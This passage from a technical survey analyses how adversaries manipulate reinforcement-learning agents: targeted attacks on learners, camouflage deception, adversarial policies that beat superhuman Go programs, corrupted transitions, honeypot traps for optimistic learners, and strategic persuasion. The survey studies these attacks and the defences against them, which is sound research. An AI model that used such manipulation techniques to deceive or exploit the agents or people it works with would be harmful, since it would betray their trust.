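In larger games, deciding whether any successful attack exists is NP-hard. The partner's policy affects both the learner's reward in each state and how often the learner visits that state, and the constraints multiply these two effects. Checking a proposed attack is much easier. If the learner keeps returning to every state whatever the two agents do, it is enough to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that means 9 comparisons instead of 511. Finding the best attack is also tractable if the partner affects the learner's rewards but not which state the learner moves to next.

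For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues use a search that treats the visit frequencies as fixed, solves the resulting easier problem, moves the partner's policy a small distance, and recomputes the frequencies. They tested it on a nine-state navigation task and on a warehouse whose manager decides how much stock to buy while the manipulator controls demand. It found attacks that changed the partner's default policy less than those found by simplified versions of the search. The changes needed grew as the learner became less exact or the manipulator's control over the partner weakened, and beyond some point the search found no attacks.

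They also trained neural-network manipulators to make the learner stop short of a goal it would normally move to. With enough weight on success, these manipulators were better at producing this behaviour than hand-written attacks. But in the two-dimensional game, a manipulator trained against a learner with random, fixed behaviour did about as well as one that had modelled the learner's training.

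### Disguising objects that everyone sees

A camouflage attack is intermediate between acting in the environment and falsifying observations. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, the manipulators change the appearance of objects they control, for example by making decoys look like valuable targets. This is a perception attack because the objects themselves stay the same. But every player sees the same disguise, whereas a manipulator with access to the sensors could show each player a different false state.

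Lu and colleagues bound how much this restriction protects players that share the same policy and see disguised objects in the same way. Suppose the manipulator finds the false view that hurts one player most and shows it to all of them. The other players may earn more than they would under false views tailored to each. If this extra reward adds up to at most C, the best camouflage leaves the players at most C better off than the best separate deceptions do. The bound is of little use if the players are in very different situations, because C may then be large.

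Their experiments compare the two attacks on unsuspecting players. The table gives the players' total reward as a share of their reward without an attack.

| Test | Camouflage | Separate false views |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of three states, two players | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| 2 × 2 board, two players | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| 3 × 3 board, three players | 39.0% | 16.7% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that camouflage rivals direct attacks on perception. The first two tests support this, but on the larger board the players kept more than twice as much reward under camouflage as under direct attacks. Camouflage does have an advantage that these results don't measure, because all the players see the same disguise. If they were given separate false views instead, they could compare observations and notice the contradictions.

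Disguises can also corrupt training. In a seven-step task, a randomly chosen disguise at a single step of the learning process led two players to learn policies that earned about 28.5% less from one starting state, even with no further attacks.

### Can training remove these weaknesses?

Go is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and the best programs play far better than any human. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a manipulator that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The manipulator loses to human amateurs and took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. In its main attack, KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and KataGo fails to recognize that the whole ring is in danger of capture.

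*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new manipulators against each. For the first, the developers of KataGo had added positions from known attacks to KataGo's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Search effort here is the number of continuations the defender simulates per move; about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

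| Defence | Defender's search effort | New manipulator's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last manipulator in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained manipulator | 512 | 81% |
| Same defender and manipulator | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

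In the nine-round series, each defender learned to beat the manipulators it had already met, and the separately trained manipulator almost never won once the defender searched more deeply. But training that manipulator took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players easily learn to handle. The defenders seem to have learned to counter particular versions of the attack rather than the general idea behind it.

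Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust player. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, since a player that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

Other ways of training against opponents have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several, including league training, in which a player practises against a varied pool of opponents. A newly trained opponent still won more than half its games against every resulting policy. *GARIP* (2026) keeps a learner close to a running average of its past policies. This made players harder to exploit in a coin-collecting game, Connect Four and Othello, but plain self-play was better in a small piece-dropping game. For language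 models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against an attacker that keeps learning improved robustness on held-out tests more than training against fixed attackers did.

Existing defences are more limited outside two-player zero-sum games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the retraining method PATROL works in zero-sum games between one player and one manipulator when the defender knows the manipulator beforehand.

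In cooperative games, training against a hostile partner can fail completely because, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, the partner can minimise the player's reward by sabotaging their shared task, which teaches the player nothing. They therefore allow only partners whose behaviour would be a best reply to some possible player. In a simulated kitchen, such a partner cut the reward of a player trained by self-play from 240 to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise when the player's strategy relied on both moving clockwise.

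The next table comes from a game in which two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. Both tests use newly trained partners that obey the restriction. In one test, the partners try to lower the player's reward, and in the other, they look for cases where a different player would have done much better.

| Player's training | Reward in training | Reward-lowering partner | Regret-raising partner |
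|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Any hostile partner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted hostile partner | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Restricted regret-raising partner | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With the restriction, adversarial training produces a player that copes with unfamiliar but sensible partners, but it does not protect the player from a partner willing to lower its own reward. When Lauffer and colleagues lifted the restriction in testing, the partner stopped collecting coins and every player scored zero. No policy could have done better, because neither agent can earn anything alone.

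## Learning while the environment itself is changed

The opponents and partners in the previous section could only make moves the game allowed. Some manipulators can change how the environment responds to an action, for example by taking over a network router and redirecting the traffic sent through it. The player still sees the true state, but an action that worked in one episode may fail in the next. If the player knows the environment and the permitted changes, it can plan against them by backward induction, as described earlier. If it knows neither, it has to learn by trial and error while the changes are happening.

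Suppose the player goes through K episodes of H steps, with S possible states at each step and A actions. Before each episode, the manipulator can change the transition probabilities, the rewards or both. After the episode, the player knows only the states it visited and the rewards it earned there. Its regret is how much less it earns over the K episodes than the best fixed policy would have earned. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed HK, so only a bound below HK is informative. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

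### When only the rewards change

If a manipulator changes only the rewards, the player can learn almost as well as in a stable environment. Because the transitions stay fixed, a given policy's expected number of visits to each state doesn't change from one episode to the next. Its expected total reward over all episodes is therefore the same as if every episode had used the average rewards.

*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, November 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order H√(NAK), where N is the number of states counted over all steps, and no algorithm can improve on that order. The improvement matters only in very long runs, because the bound also contains a large fixed term. With ten steps, ten states at each step and two actions, that term is 8 × 10¹⁰, so the bound falls below HK only after about eight billion episodes.

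### A budget for corruption

Changes to the transitions are much harder to handle. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees. In its model, most episodes follow one fixed environment, but the manipulator controls the rewards and transitions in C episodes, and the player does not know which ones. The paper's examples of such corruption include click fraud in online advertising and patients who do not follow their prescriptions.

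The timing of the corruption matters because most learning algorithms with good guarantees are optimistic, meaning they choose the action with the highest plausible value given the data so far. If the manipulator makes the best action look bad in the first few episodes, an optimistic learner may rarely try it again and so may not collect the data that would correct the mistake. A more cautious learner could choose at random among the actions it has not yet ruled out. That works in one-step problems, but with two actions and ten steps, a random player follows any particular sequence of actions only once in 1,024 episodes on average. Lykouris and colleagues proved that the regret of this approach can grow exponentially with the episode length H, so they combined it with optimism.

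Their regret bound was of order (1 + C)√K + C². Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to

√K + C.

Suppose an episode's total reward is at most 1 and the manipulator corrupts 100 of 10,000 episodes. The newer bound on regret is 200, while the older one is 20,100, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000.

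The player does not need to know the amount of corruption, C, in advance. Wei and colleagues run several copies of a learning algorithm, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption, and choose one copy to act in each episode. A copy that assumes too little corruption learns quickly but is easy to mislead, while one that assumes too much is safe but slow. The method compares the copies' rewards and does nearly as well as if C had been known from the start.

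No algorithm can avoid the C term when the comparison is with the best policy for the uncorrupted environment. The manipulator can use its budget at the start to make all actions look equally good until the budget runs out. It can do more damage if only the changes the player encounters count against the budget. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) considers a state with d actions, each equally likely to be the best. The manipulator needs to interfere only when the player tries the best one. After dC/2 visits, a player that spreads its choices evenly has tried it about C/2 times, so the manipulator still has budget left and the player has learned nothing. The loss is then proportional to dC.

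### What the budget measures

Counting corrupted episodes treats a slight change and a complete one alike. A finer measure appears in Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*. If P_k gives the transition probabilities in episode k, the corruption is

C = min over P′ of Σ_k Σ_h max over (s, a) of ‖P_k(· | s, a) − P′(· | s, a)‖₁.

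Here P′ is the fixed environment that best fits everything the manipulator did. For each step of each episode, the formula finds the state and action whose transition probabilities differ most from P′ and adds the absolute differences to the total. If a router normally delivers a message with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses it, lowering that probability to 0.4 for one episode adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Diverting every message adds at most 2.

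A learner normally keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and narrows it as data come in. Jin and colleagues widen this range by an amount proportional to C/m, where m is the number of times the player has tried that action in that state. For example, if 50 of 1,000 observations may be false, the observed frequency can be wrong by 0.05. For a fixed C, the extra width shrinks toward zero as m grows.

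Their regret is also of order √K + C, but it is measured against the best policy for the altered environments the player faced. Changes to the rewards therefore don't increase this bound, however large they are.

Both results become useless if the manipulator changes a single step in every episode. Suppose it controls one router and sends messages to the right destination in odd episodes and to the wrong one in even episodes. No fixed P′ fits both, and the best one is off by an average of 1 per episode. C therefore equals K, and a bound of √K + K doesn't guarantee that the player ever learns, even though the rest of the network is stable.

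### When every transition can change

At the other extreme, the manipulator can choose all the transition probabilities afresh in each episode. Estimating the average environment then no longer helps. For example, a corridor might have two doors that are both open in half of the episodes and both shut in the rest. A player gets through in half of the episodes, but in the average environment, where each door is open half the time independently, it would get through only a quarter of the time.

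The best policy may also need memory. In an ordinary MDP the current state is enough, but here earlier states can reveal which environment the manipulator chose. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two environments alternate over five episodes. The best Markovian policy has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy that remembers an earlier state has zero loss.

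They prove that the smallest achievable worst-case regret, measured against history-dependent policies, is of order

√((SA)^H K).

The bound grows with √K, so the player does learn eventually, but the factor in front is exponential in the length of an episode.

A simpler construction in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, by Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, shows where the exponential comes from. Each step has a good state and a bad state, and there is a secret sequence of H actions. The player stays in the good state as long as it follows the sequence. After one wrong action, it moves to the bad state and remains there. Only the final loss depends on which state the player ends in, and it is slightly lower on average for the good state.

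Normally the player could work out the sequence one action at a time, because the next state would show whether each action was correct. The manipulator prevents this by choosing at random, for every step of every episode, which of the two states is the good one. The states then give the player no information about the sequence, so it can learn only from the final loss. With two actions and ten steps, it has to compare 1,024 complete sequences. Regret is therefore at least of order √(A^H K).

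Wang and colleagues make the correct action also depend on the states the player has passed through. In each episode, the manipulator picks one of the paths that a secret history-dependent policy could follow and arranges the transitions so that only this path leads to a good end. A wrong action leads to random states, so the player cannot tell that it has left the path. The player now has to learn the right actions for exponentially many histories.

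Their algorithm avoids estimating transitions altogether. To judge how another policy would have done in the episode it has just played, the player multiplies the loss it received by

(probability that the other policy takes these actions) / (probability that its own policy takes them).

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the player chose each of ten actions by a coin toss, a policy that would have chosen the same ten with certainty gets a weight of 1,024, and a policy that would never have chosen one of them gets a weight of 0.

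This difficulty depends on the player not knowing the transition probabilities. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that if the player sees them in full after each episode, regret against Markovian policies is at most of order √(H³S²AK), with no exponential factor. Earlier work showed that finding good policies still takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

### A few vulnerable steps

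Most real systems are partly stable and partly hostile. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore let the manipulator control the transitions at the same Λ steps in every episode. Transitions at the other steps follow fixed but unknown probabilities, while the rewards can change at any step.

Many learning algorithms for changing rewards work with occupancy measures, where q(s, a) is the probability that a policy reaches state s at a given step and takes action a there. If the transitions are fixed, each policy has a single occupancy measure, and the player can search for the best measure. A manipulator that controls even one step can make the same policy reach s often in some episodes and never in others.

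The solution is to separate what the manipulator controls from what it does not. Let a condition c record what happened at the vulnerable steps, such as "in state x the player took action a and arrived in y". The conditioned occupancy measure μ(s, a, c) is the probability of reaching s, taking a and satisfying c, *given that* the manipulator's transitions allow c. The ordinary occupancy measure in episode k is then

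q_k(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c) ρ_k(c),

where ρ_k(c) is the probability, in that episode, that the manipulator's transitions produce the outcomes listed in c.

For example, suppose a policy reaches a vulnerable router x with probability 0.8 and sends its message towards y half the time. From y, the message reaches its goal with probability 0.9. Then μ is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the router forwards messages to y in one episode and diverts them in the next, ρ falls from 1 to 0, and the chance of success by this route falls from 0.36 to 0. But μ stays the same, so the player has a stable quantity to learn and improve.

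The player can treat the changing factor ρ as part of the losses. A loss ℓ that counts only when the manipulator allows c is equivalent to a loss of ρ_k(c) × ℓ, and learners can already handle losses that change arbitrarily. The player records a loss only in the episodes where c occurs, so the average of what it records already includes ρ, and it does not have to estimate ρ separately.

The regret is exponential in Λ instead of H. In the abstract, the bound for consecutive vulnerable steps is H√(K(SA)^(Λ+1)), but the theorem in the body has an extra factor of √S and lower-order terms. The table compares the bounds for S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, where regret cannot exceed 10K.

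| Transitions under the manipulator's control | Regret bound | Episodes before it falls below 10K |
|---|---|---|
| One step, as in the abstract | 200√K | 400 |
| One step, leading term of the theorem | 632√K | 4,000 |
| One step, all terms of the theorem | 2,046√K + 200,000 | 77,000 |
| All steps, against Markovian policies | 3,200√K | 100,000 |
| All steps, against history-dependent policies | 3,200,000√K | 10¹¹ |

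If only one step is vulnerable, the player should learn something useful within a feasible number of episodes, though probably not within 400. If every step is vulnerable, the difficulty depends heavily on which policy the player is compared with. Matching the best Markovian policy is much easier than matching the best policy with memory, and the latter is hopeless at this size. Wang and colleagues prove that a manipulator can keep the regret roughly proportional to K for more than 10¹³ episodes.

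The choice of comparison also matters more here when the vulnerable stretch is longer. If three consecutive steps are vulnerable, the leading term is about 12,600√K against history-dependent policies but only 1,260√K against Markovian ones. The second algorithm achieves this by choosing a complete plan for the vulnerable stretch when it arrives there. It then has to learn only where each plan leads, and one episode gives it information about every plan that would have led to the same actions. But the algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

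A player that does not know which steps are vulnerable can run a separate learner for every possible choice of Λ steps and gradually favour the one that does best. This adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret, though Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that the term is necessary.

The budget model suits rare attacks that could occur at any step, while the model with Λ vulnerable steps suits constant attacks at a few fixed steps. Neither model suits a manipulator that attacks one step in every episode but picks a different step each time, because the total corruption grows with K and every step counts as vulnerable.

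### When the manipulator reacts to the player

Ordinary regret measures how much more another policy would have earned in the episodes that took place. This comparison makes sense if the manipulator fixes its changes in advance, as Jin et al. and Wang et al. assume, but it can be seriously misleading if the manipulator responds to the player's actions, because another policy would have provoked different responses.

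In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) mention a government that sets tax rates while its citizens decide where to live. Ordinary regret would measure the effect of a higher rate as if all current residents would have stayed.

They use *policy regret* instead. Let f_k be the rule by which the manipulator chooses its behaviour in episode k, given all the player's policies π₁, …, π_k up to and including that episode. If V(π, ν) is the value of policy π when the manipulator behaves according to ν, the two measures are

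- ordinary regret: max over π of Σ_k [ V(π, f_k(π₁, …, π_k)) − V(π_k, f_k(π₁, …, π_k)) ];
- policy regret: max over π of Σ_k [ V(π, f_k(π, …, π)) − V(π_k, f_k(π₁, …, π_k)) ].

Policy regret differs only in its first term, where the manipulator responds to the alternative policy as if the player had used it from the beginning.

The two can differ completely. In Nguyen-Tang and Arora's construction, the manipulator knows the player's learning algorithm and reacts only to its first policy. Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and the algorithm starts with A at least half the time. The manipulator makes every policy earn 0 in every episode if the player starts with A, and 1 if it starts with B.

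A player that opens with A earns nothing after that, whatever it does. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no other policy would have earned anything in those episodes. But its policy regret is K, because a player that had used B from the beginning would have earned 1 in every episode. The algorithm's expected policy regret is therefore at least K/2. More data cannot help, because the player's only mistake was its first move, which it cannot undo.

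### What makes learning possible again

Nguyen-Tang and Arora add restrictions on the manipulator until learning becomes feasible.

| The manipulator's response | Policy regret in the worst case |
|---|---|
| May depend on all past policies | Proportional to K |
| Depends on a limited number of recent policies, by a rule that may change | At least of order √K, with an exponential factor |
| Depends on recent policies by a fixed rule | Can grow with the number of available policies |
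| The same, and the rule is consistent | Of order √K, with no exponential factor |

A manipulator with limited memory cannot punish the player forever for its first move. Learning can still take too long, even if the manipulator also follows a fixed rule when responding to the player's policies. It may reward one secret policy and respond to all others in the same unhelpful way, so the player has to try policies one by one. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Seeing the manipulator's whole strategy after each episode would not help, because it would not reveal how the manipulator responds to policies the player has not tried.

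Consistency means that if two of the player's policies agree in some state at some step, the manipulator responds to both the same way there. The player then must learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action, or 200 in this example. The guarantee becomes informative after a few hundred thousand episodes if the manipulator also has two actions and reacts only to the current policy.

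If the manipulator remembers the last m policies, the player must also change policy less often. It has to use each new policy for m − 1 episodes, without learning anything from them, before the manipulator's responses depend on that policy alone.

An opponent that pursues its own interests can violate consistency when it plans ahead, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for such an opponent. In the earlier game with L and R, the manipulator does best by moving the player to L if the player would choose A there, and to R if the player would choose B. The player's two policies agree at the first step, but the manipulator responds to them differently at that step because they differ later. The result still holds under small inconsistencies, with a penalty that grows in proportion to K.

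### Luring an optimistic learner

An optimistic learner offers a reactive manipulator a particularly simple target. In July 2026, Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, analysed a repeated game with a single state. The learner uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a standard method for repeated choices. In round t it picks the action j with the highest index

(average reward from j so far) + c√(ln t / N_j),

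where N_j is the number of times it has tried j, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.

The manipulator works in two phases. In the honeypot phase, it rewards one target action generously, which raises that action's average reward. In the trap phase, it acts in its own interest and makes the target action worse than the alternative. The learner keeps choosing the target action until the earlier rewards no longer keep that average high.

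In one example, the target action earns the learner 1 during the honeypot phase, while the other action earns 0. After the switch, the target earns 0.45 and the other action earns 0.55. With c = 0.2 and a honeypot phase of about 1,000 rounds, the learner stays with the target, now the worse action, for another 3,526 rounds.

The deception is profitable only if the manipulator gains more during the trap than it loses during the honeypot. Kocabay and colleagues measure both against the strong Stackelberg value, which is what a manipulator that commits first can earn if the learner breaks ties in its favour. In the example, this value is 10/11 per round. The manipulator earns nothing during the honeypot, falling about 911 short of this value in total, and earns 1 per round during the trap, exceeding it by only about 320 in total. The example therefore does not satisfy the paper's own condition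 for profit.

In the simulation, a manipulator that returned to the Stackelberg strategy after the trap earned 150,188 over 200,000 rounds, compared with 95,009 for one that used the Stackelberg strategy throughout. Both earned less than the Stackelberg value, which is about 181,800 over that many rounds. The non-deceptive manipulator probably did badly because its strategy leaves the learner indifferent between the two actions, and a UCB learner does not break ties in either player's favour. A strategy slightly more generous to the learner would have removed the tie and earned more than the deception did.

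The deception gained almost nothing in a simulated security game and lost heavily in randomly generated games. A learner that watched for sudden drops in reward escaped the deception after three rounds.

By two measures, the trap also does the learner little harm. Over the first 4,528 rounds, the learner earned about 2,590, more than the 2,264 it would have received under the Stackelberg strategy. Its ordinary regret was essentially zero, since no single action would have earned more over the whole period. The theorem shows that a manipulator can exploit a UCB learner for a predictable length of time in suitable games, but it does not cover environments with several states, where optimistic learners are also standard.

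### What carries over to false observations

All these players see the true state. If the manipulator falsifies observations instead, some of the results still hold, depending on what the player uses to learn.

The budget bounds should still hold if the manipulator lies in only a few episodes. Each such episode adds at most one false transition per step to the player's records, and the wider ranges used by Jin and colleagues allow for errors of this size whatever causes them. The player also loses at most H in real reward in each of these episodes. The published proofs would need adapting, because they assume that the data in a corrupted episode come from some altered MDP. If the manipulator lies in every episode, the bounds are useless for the same reason as before.

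Conditioned occupancy measures do not carry over directly, because they require the player to see what happened at the vulnerable steps. Even one false report disrupts two transitions, the one into the misreported state and the one out of it. The transition out depends on the true state, which the player never saw, but the method requires it to depend only on the displayed state and the action.

The method of Wang and colleagues is more promising. It uses only the player's action probabilities and the losses the player receives, so its estimates remain correct on average even if every displayed state is false. This requires the losses to be genuine and the manipulator to fix its reporting rule for each episode in advance. The player could then match the best policy based on the same false reports, which may be far worse than the best policy based on the true states. For example, if the manipulator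 in the guessing game always reports "2", the best policy based on those reports earns 2/3. The player would still need a number of episodes exponential in H.

No general method can avoid that exponential, because the lower bound with the secret sequence applies here almost unchanged. The two states and their transitions stay fixed, and the manipulator reports one of the two states at random at every step. The player sees the same coin tosses as before and again has to compare all A^H sequences. The manipulator needs no strategy, only uninformative reports, as in the information-destroying attacks on training.

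Policy regret matters just as much when the manipulator controls only the reports. Suppose that in the guessing game the manipulator reports honestly forever if the player begins by believing the reports, but reports "2" forever if the player begins by ignoring them and guessing 2. A player that ignores the reports earns 2/3 per round and has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 1/3 per round because believing them from the start would have earned it 1. The positive results of Nguyen-Tang and Arora do not help this player, because they assume that the player sees the true state and the manipulator's action at every step. A player that sees only reports cannot tell which ones were false.

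## Influencing a rational player through disclosure and false preferences

Many of the attacks described so far rely on a player that misunderstands its observations. A manipulator can also influence a player that knows exactly how the manipulator decides what to reveal. Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, models this situation. The manipulator, called the sender in this literature, announces a rule for what it will reveal and must then follow it. The player uses the rule to update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, then does what is best for itself. The sender's utility may or may not conflict with the player's. For example, a navigation app may use its knowledge of the traffic to steer drivers away from quiet streets.

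### A single recommendation

Suppose the sender in the guessing game earns 1 whenever the player guesses 1, whatever the true state. If the sender reveals nothing, the player guesses 2 and the sender earns 0. If it reports honestly, the player guesses 1 only in state 1, and the sender earns 1/3 on average.

The sender can earn more by mixing false recommendations with true ones. Let it always recommend "1" in state 1, and recommend "1" with probability x in state 2. After hearing "1", the player gives state 1 a probability of

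(1/3) / (1/3 + 2x/3) = 1/(1 + 2x).

Guessing 1 is a best reply if this is at least 1/2, so x can be at most 1/2. With x = 1/2, the player hears "1" two-thirds of the time. If it breaks the tie in the sender's favour, the sender earns 2/3. The player is right whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 2, so it also earns 2/3. (If the player broke ties the other way, the sender could use x = 0.49 and earn 0.66.)

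No other rule does better for the sender. A Bayesian player's beliefs must average to the prior, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) calls Bayes plausibility. The player guesses 1 only when its belief in state 1 is at least 1/2. If that happened more than two-thirds of the time, its average belief would exceed the prior of 1/3.

In general, the best rule is the solution of a linear programme. Let μ(θ) be the prior probability of the hidden fact θ, and π(a | θ) the probability that the sender recommends action a. If u is the player's reward and v the sender's, the sender maximises

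Σ_θ Σₐ μ(θ) π(a | θ) v(θ, a)

subject to the persuasiveness constraint that, for all actions a and b,

Σ_θ μ(θ) π(a | θ) [u(θ, a) − u(θ, b)] ≥ 0.

The constraint means that a player told to take a cannot expect to do better by taking b. In the guessing game, the constraint for the recommendation "1" is 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0, which again gives x ≤ 1/2.

The player in this example earns exactly what it would have earned by ignoring the sender. It can never expect to earn less, because making its usual guess after every signal is always an option, and it departs from that guess only when the signal gives it reason to. If g is the signal, then

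Σ_g P(g) maxₐ E[u(a) | g] ≥ maxₐ Σ_g P(g) E[u(a) | g] = maxₐ E[u(a)].

A purely hostile sender therefore gains nothing by sending signals to such a player. But this protection requires the player to know the rule, so a naive player does not have it.

Private information strengthens the player's position. Suppose the player also has the secret 60% sensor described earlier. The sensor alone would not change the player's guess, but a reading of "2" makes the player doubt a recommendation of "1". The sender must therefore lower x from 1/2 to 1/3 for the player to follow every recommendation. This is the sender's best rule, and it earns the sender 5/9 and the player 7/9. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the sender does not know how informative the player's private signal is and must learn this over repeated rounds.

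### Short-sighted players

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) and *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extend persuasion to MDPs. Unlike in the SA-MDP, both parties see the true state s. Only the sender sees an extra parameter θ, drawn afresh at each step from a known distribution μ_s. For a ride-sharing platform, s might be the number of drivers in each district and θ the current demand for rides. The sender recommends an action, the player chooses one, and the environment moves to the next state.

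A short-sighted player considers only its immediate reward. In the model of Wu and colleagues, a new player arrives at every step and then leaves, so being short-sighted is rational. The sender plans ahead, and the value of a state to it is

V(s) = max over π of Σ_θ Σₐ μ_s(θ) π(a | s, θ) [ v(s, θ, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where π must satisfy the persuasiveness constraint in s. (Wu and colleagues also let θ affect the transition.) Once the later values are known, this is the same kind of linear programme as before, with the sender's future value added to its reward. The constraint in one state does not involve the rules in other states, so the sender can solve the problem state by state. Gan and colleagues prove that it can find an optimal rule in polynomial time even when the process has no fixed end.

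The player's guarantee does not fully hold. Suppose a second step after the guessing game gives the player a bonus of 1 if it guessed 2 and nothing if it guessed 1. Without signals, the player would guess 2 and earn 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. A short-sighted player follows the sender's recommendations and earns 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. It loses nothing in the first step, but the recommendations leave it worse off in the second. When there is a stream of players, the later ones bear this loss.

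A far-sighted player, which maximises its total reward, keeps the guarantee because it can ignore every signal and follow the policy it would have used without them, and the sender can affect its rewards only through signals. In the two-step example, it would guess 1 only if it were certain of state 1, and would still earn 5/3.

Signals can also have lasting effects by changing the player's beliefs. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) considers a hidden state that changes over time regardless of what the player does. The sender faces an MDP whose state is the player's current belief. In each round, the sender splits this belief into several possible beliefs that average back to it, and each of these shifts with the expected change in the hidden state. If the state of the guessing game never changes and the player never sees its score, the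 sender needs to make only one recommendation, after which the player keeps guessing 1 with probability 2/3.

### Far-sighted players

A far-sighted player is harder to plan for because its willingness to follow current advice depends on what it expects to learn later, so the sender can no longer choose its rule for each state separately. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal memoryless rule is NP-hard.

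The proof uses the problem of choosing as many nodes as possible in a network without choosing two neighbours. The sender earns a reward when the player visits a node and then leaves the network. To attract the player to a node, the sender has to offer information there, but if it also offers information at a neighbouring node, the player goes there instead of leaving. The best disclosure rule therefore solves the network problem, for which even approximate solutions are NP-hard to find.

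A smaller example from the same paper shows the conflict. In s₀ the player can make a safe move or choose between two risky ones. The right risky move gives the player and the sender a reward of 1 each, while the wrong one gives the player −1. Either risky move leads to s₁, from which the player can return to s₀ or go on to s₂, the state the sender wants it to reach. The discount factor is 1/2.

| Sender's strategy | Player | Sender earns |
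|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | Either kind | 0 |
| Reveal the right move in s₀ | Short-sighted | 6 |
| Reveal the right move in s₀ | Far-sighted | 4/3 |
| Recommend the right move 10% of the time, a random risky move otherwise | Far-sighted | 5.55 |
| Reveal the right move, but stop all advice after any disobedience | Far-sighted | 6 |

With full information, the far-sighted player keeps returning to s₀ to collect another easy reward. The sender can discourage this by making its advice less valuable or by threatening to withdraw it.

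The threat of permanent silence works in general, and the sender can compute a strategy that uses it in polynomial time. The sender first finds its best rule for advising a player that cares about future rewards but expects no further advice. The future value of each action is fixed for that player, so this problem is as easy as the one with a short-sighted player. The sender then threatens to stop advising a far-sighted player permanently if it disobeys. A player that obeys can expect at least as much as it would earn without advice, so obeying is a best reply. Gan and colleagues note that this strategy need not be the best among those that use memory.

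### Information as payment

A sender with memory can also reward obedience with future information. Suppose the player plays two independent rounds of the guessing game and the sender earns 1 only if the first guess is 1. The sender always recommends "1" in the first round, which reveals nothing. It promises an honest report in the second round if the player obeys, and no report otherwise. The player expects to earn 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 by obeying and 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 by disobeying. If the player breaks this tie in the sender's favor, the sender gets the guess it wants every time. A sender whose second report could not depend on the first guess would get that guess only two-thirds of the time.

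*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves that such history-dependent rules can beat every memoryless one. A rule that depends on the full history is usually too large to write down. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are about 5 × 10¹² possible histories by the last step. The paper therefore replaces the history with a single number, the promise, which is a lower bound on the reward the player can still expect if it obeys.

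At each step, the sender looks up the current promise, recommends an action and sets a new promise for each possible next state. The scheme is sound if two conditions hold.

- *Honesty.* The expected reward now plus the expected next promise must be at least the current promise.
- *Persuasiveness.* Following the recommendation must be at least as good as any other action followed by silence.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step and considers only promises on a fixed grid. If the player will tolerate a loss of up to ε from obeying, a grid spacing of ε/(2H) is fine enough for H steps. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the grid contains about 2,000 possible promises. The sender then earns at least as much as under the best exactly persuasive rule, and the computation takes time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. The NP-hardness result still applies to memoryless rules, so allowing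 memory makes the sender's problem easier here.

### When the sender has to learn

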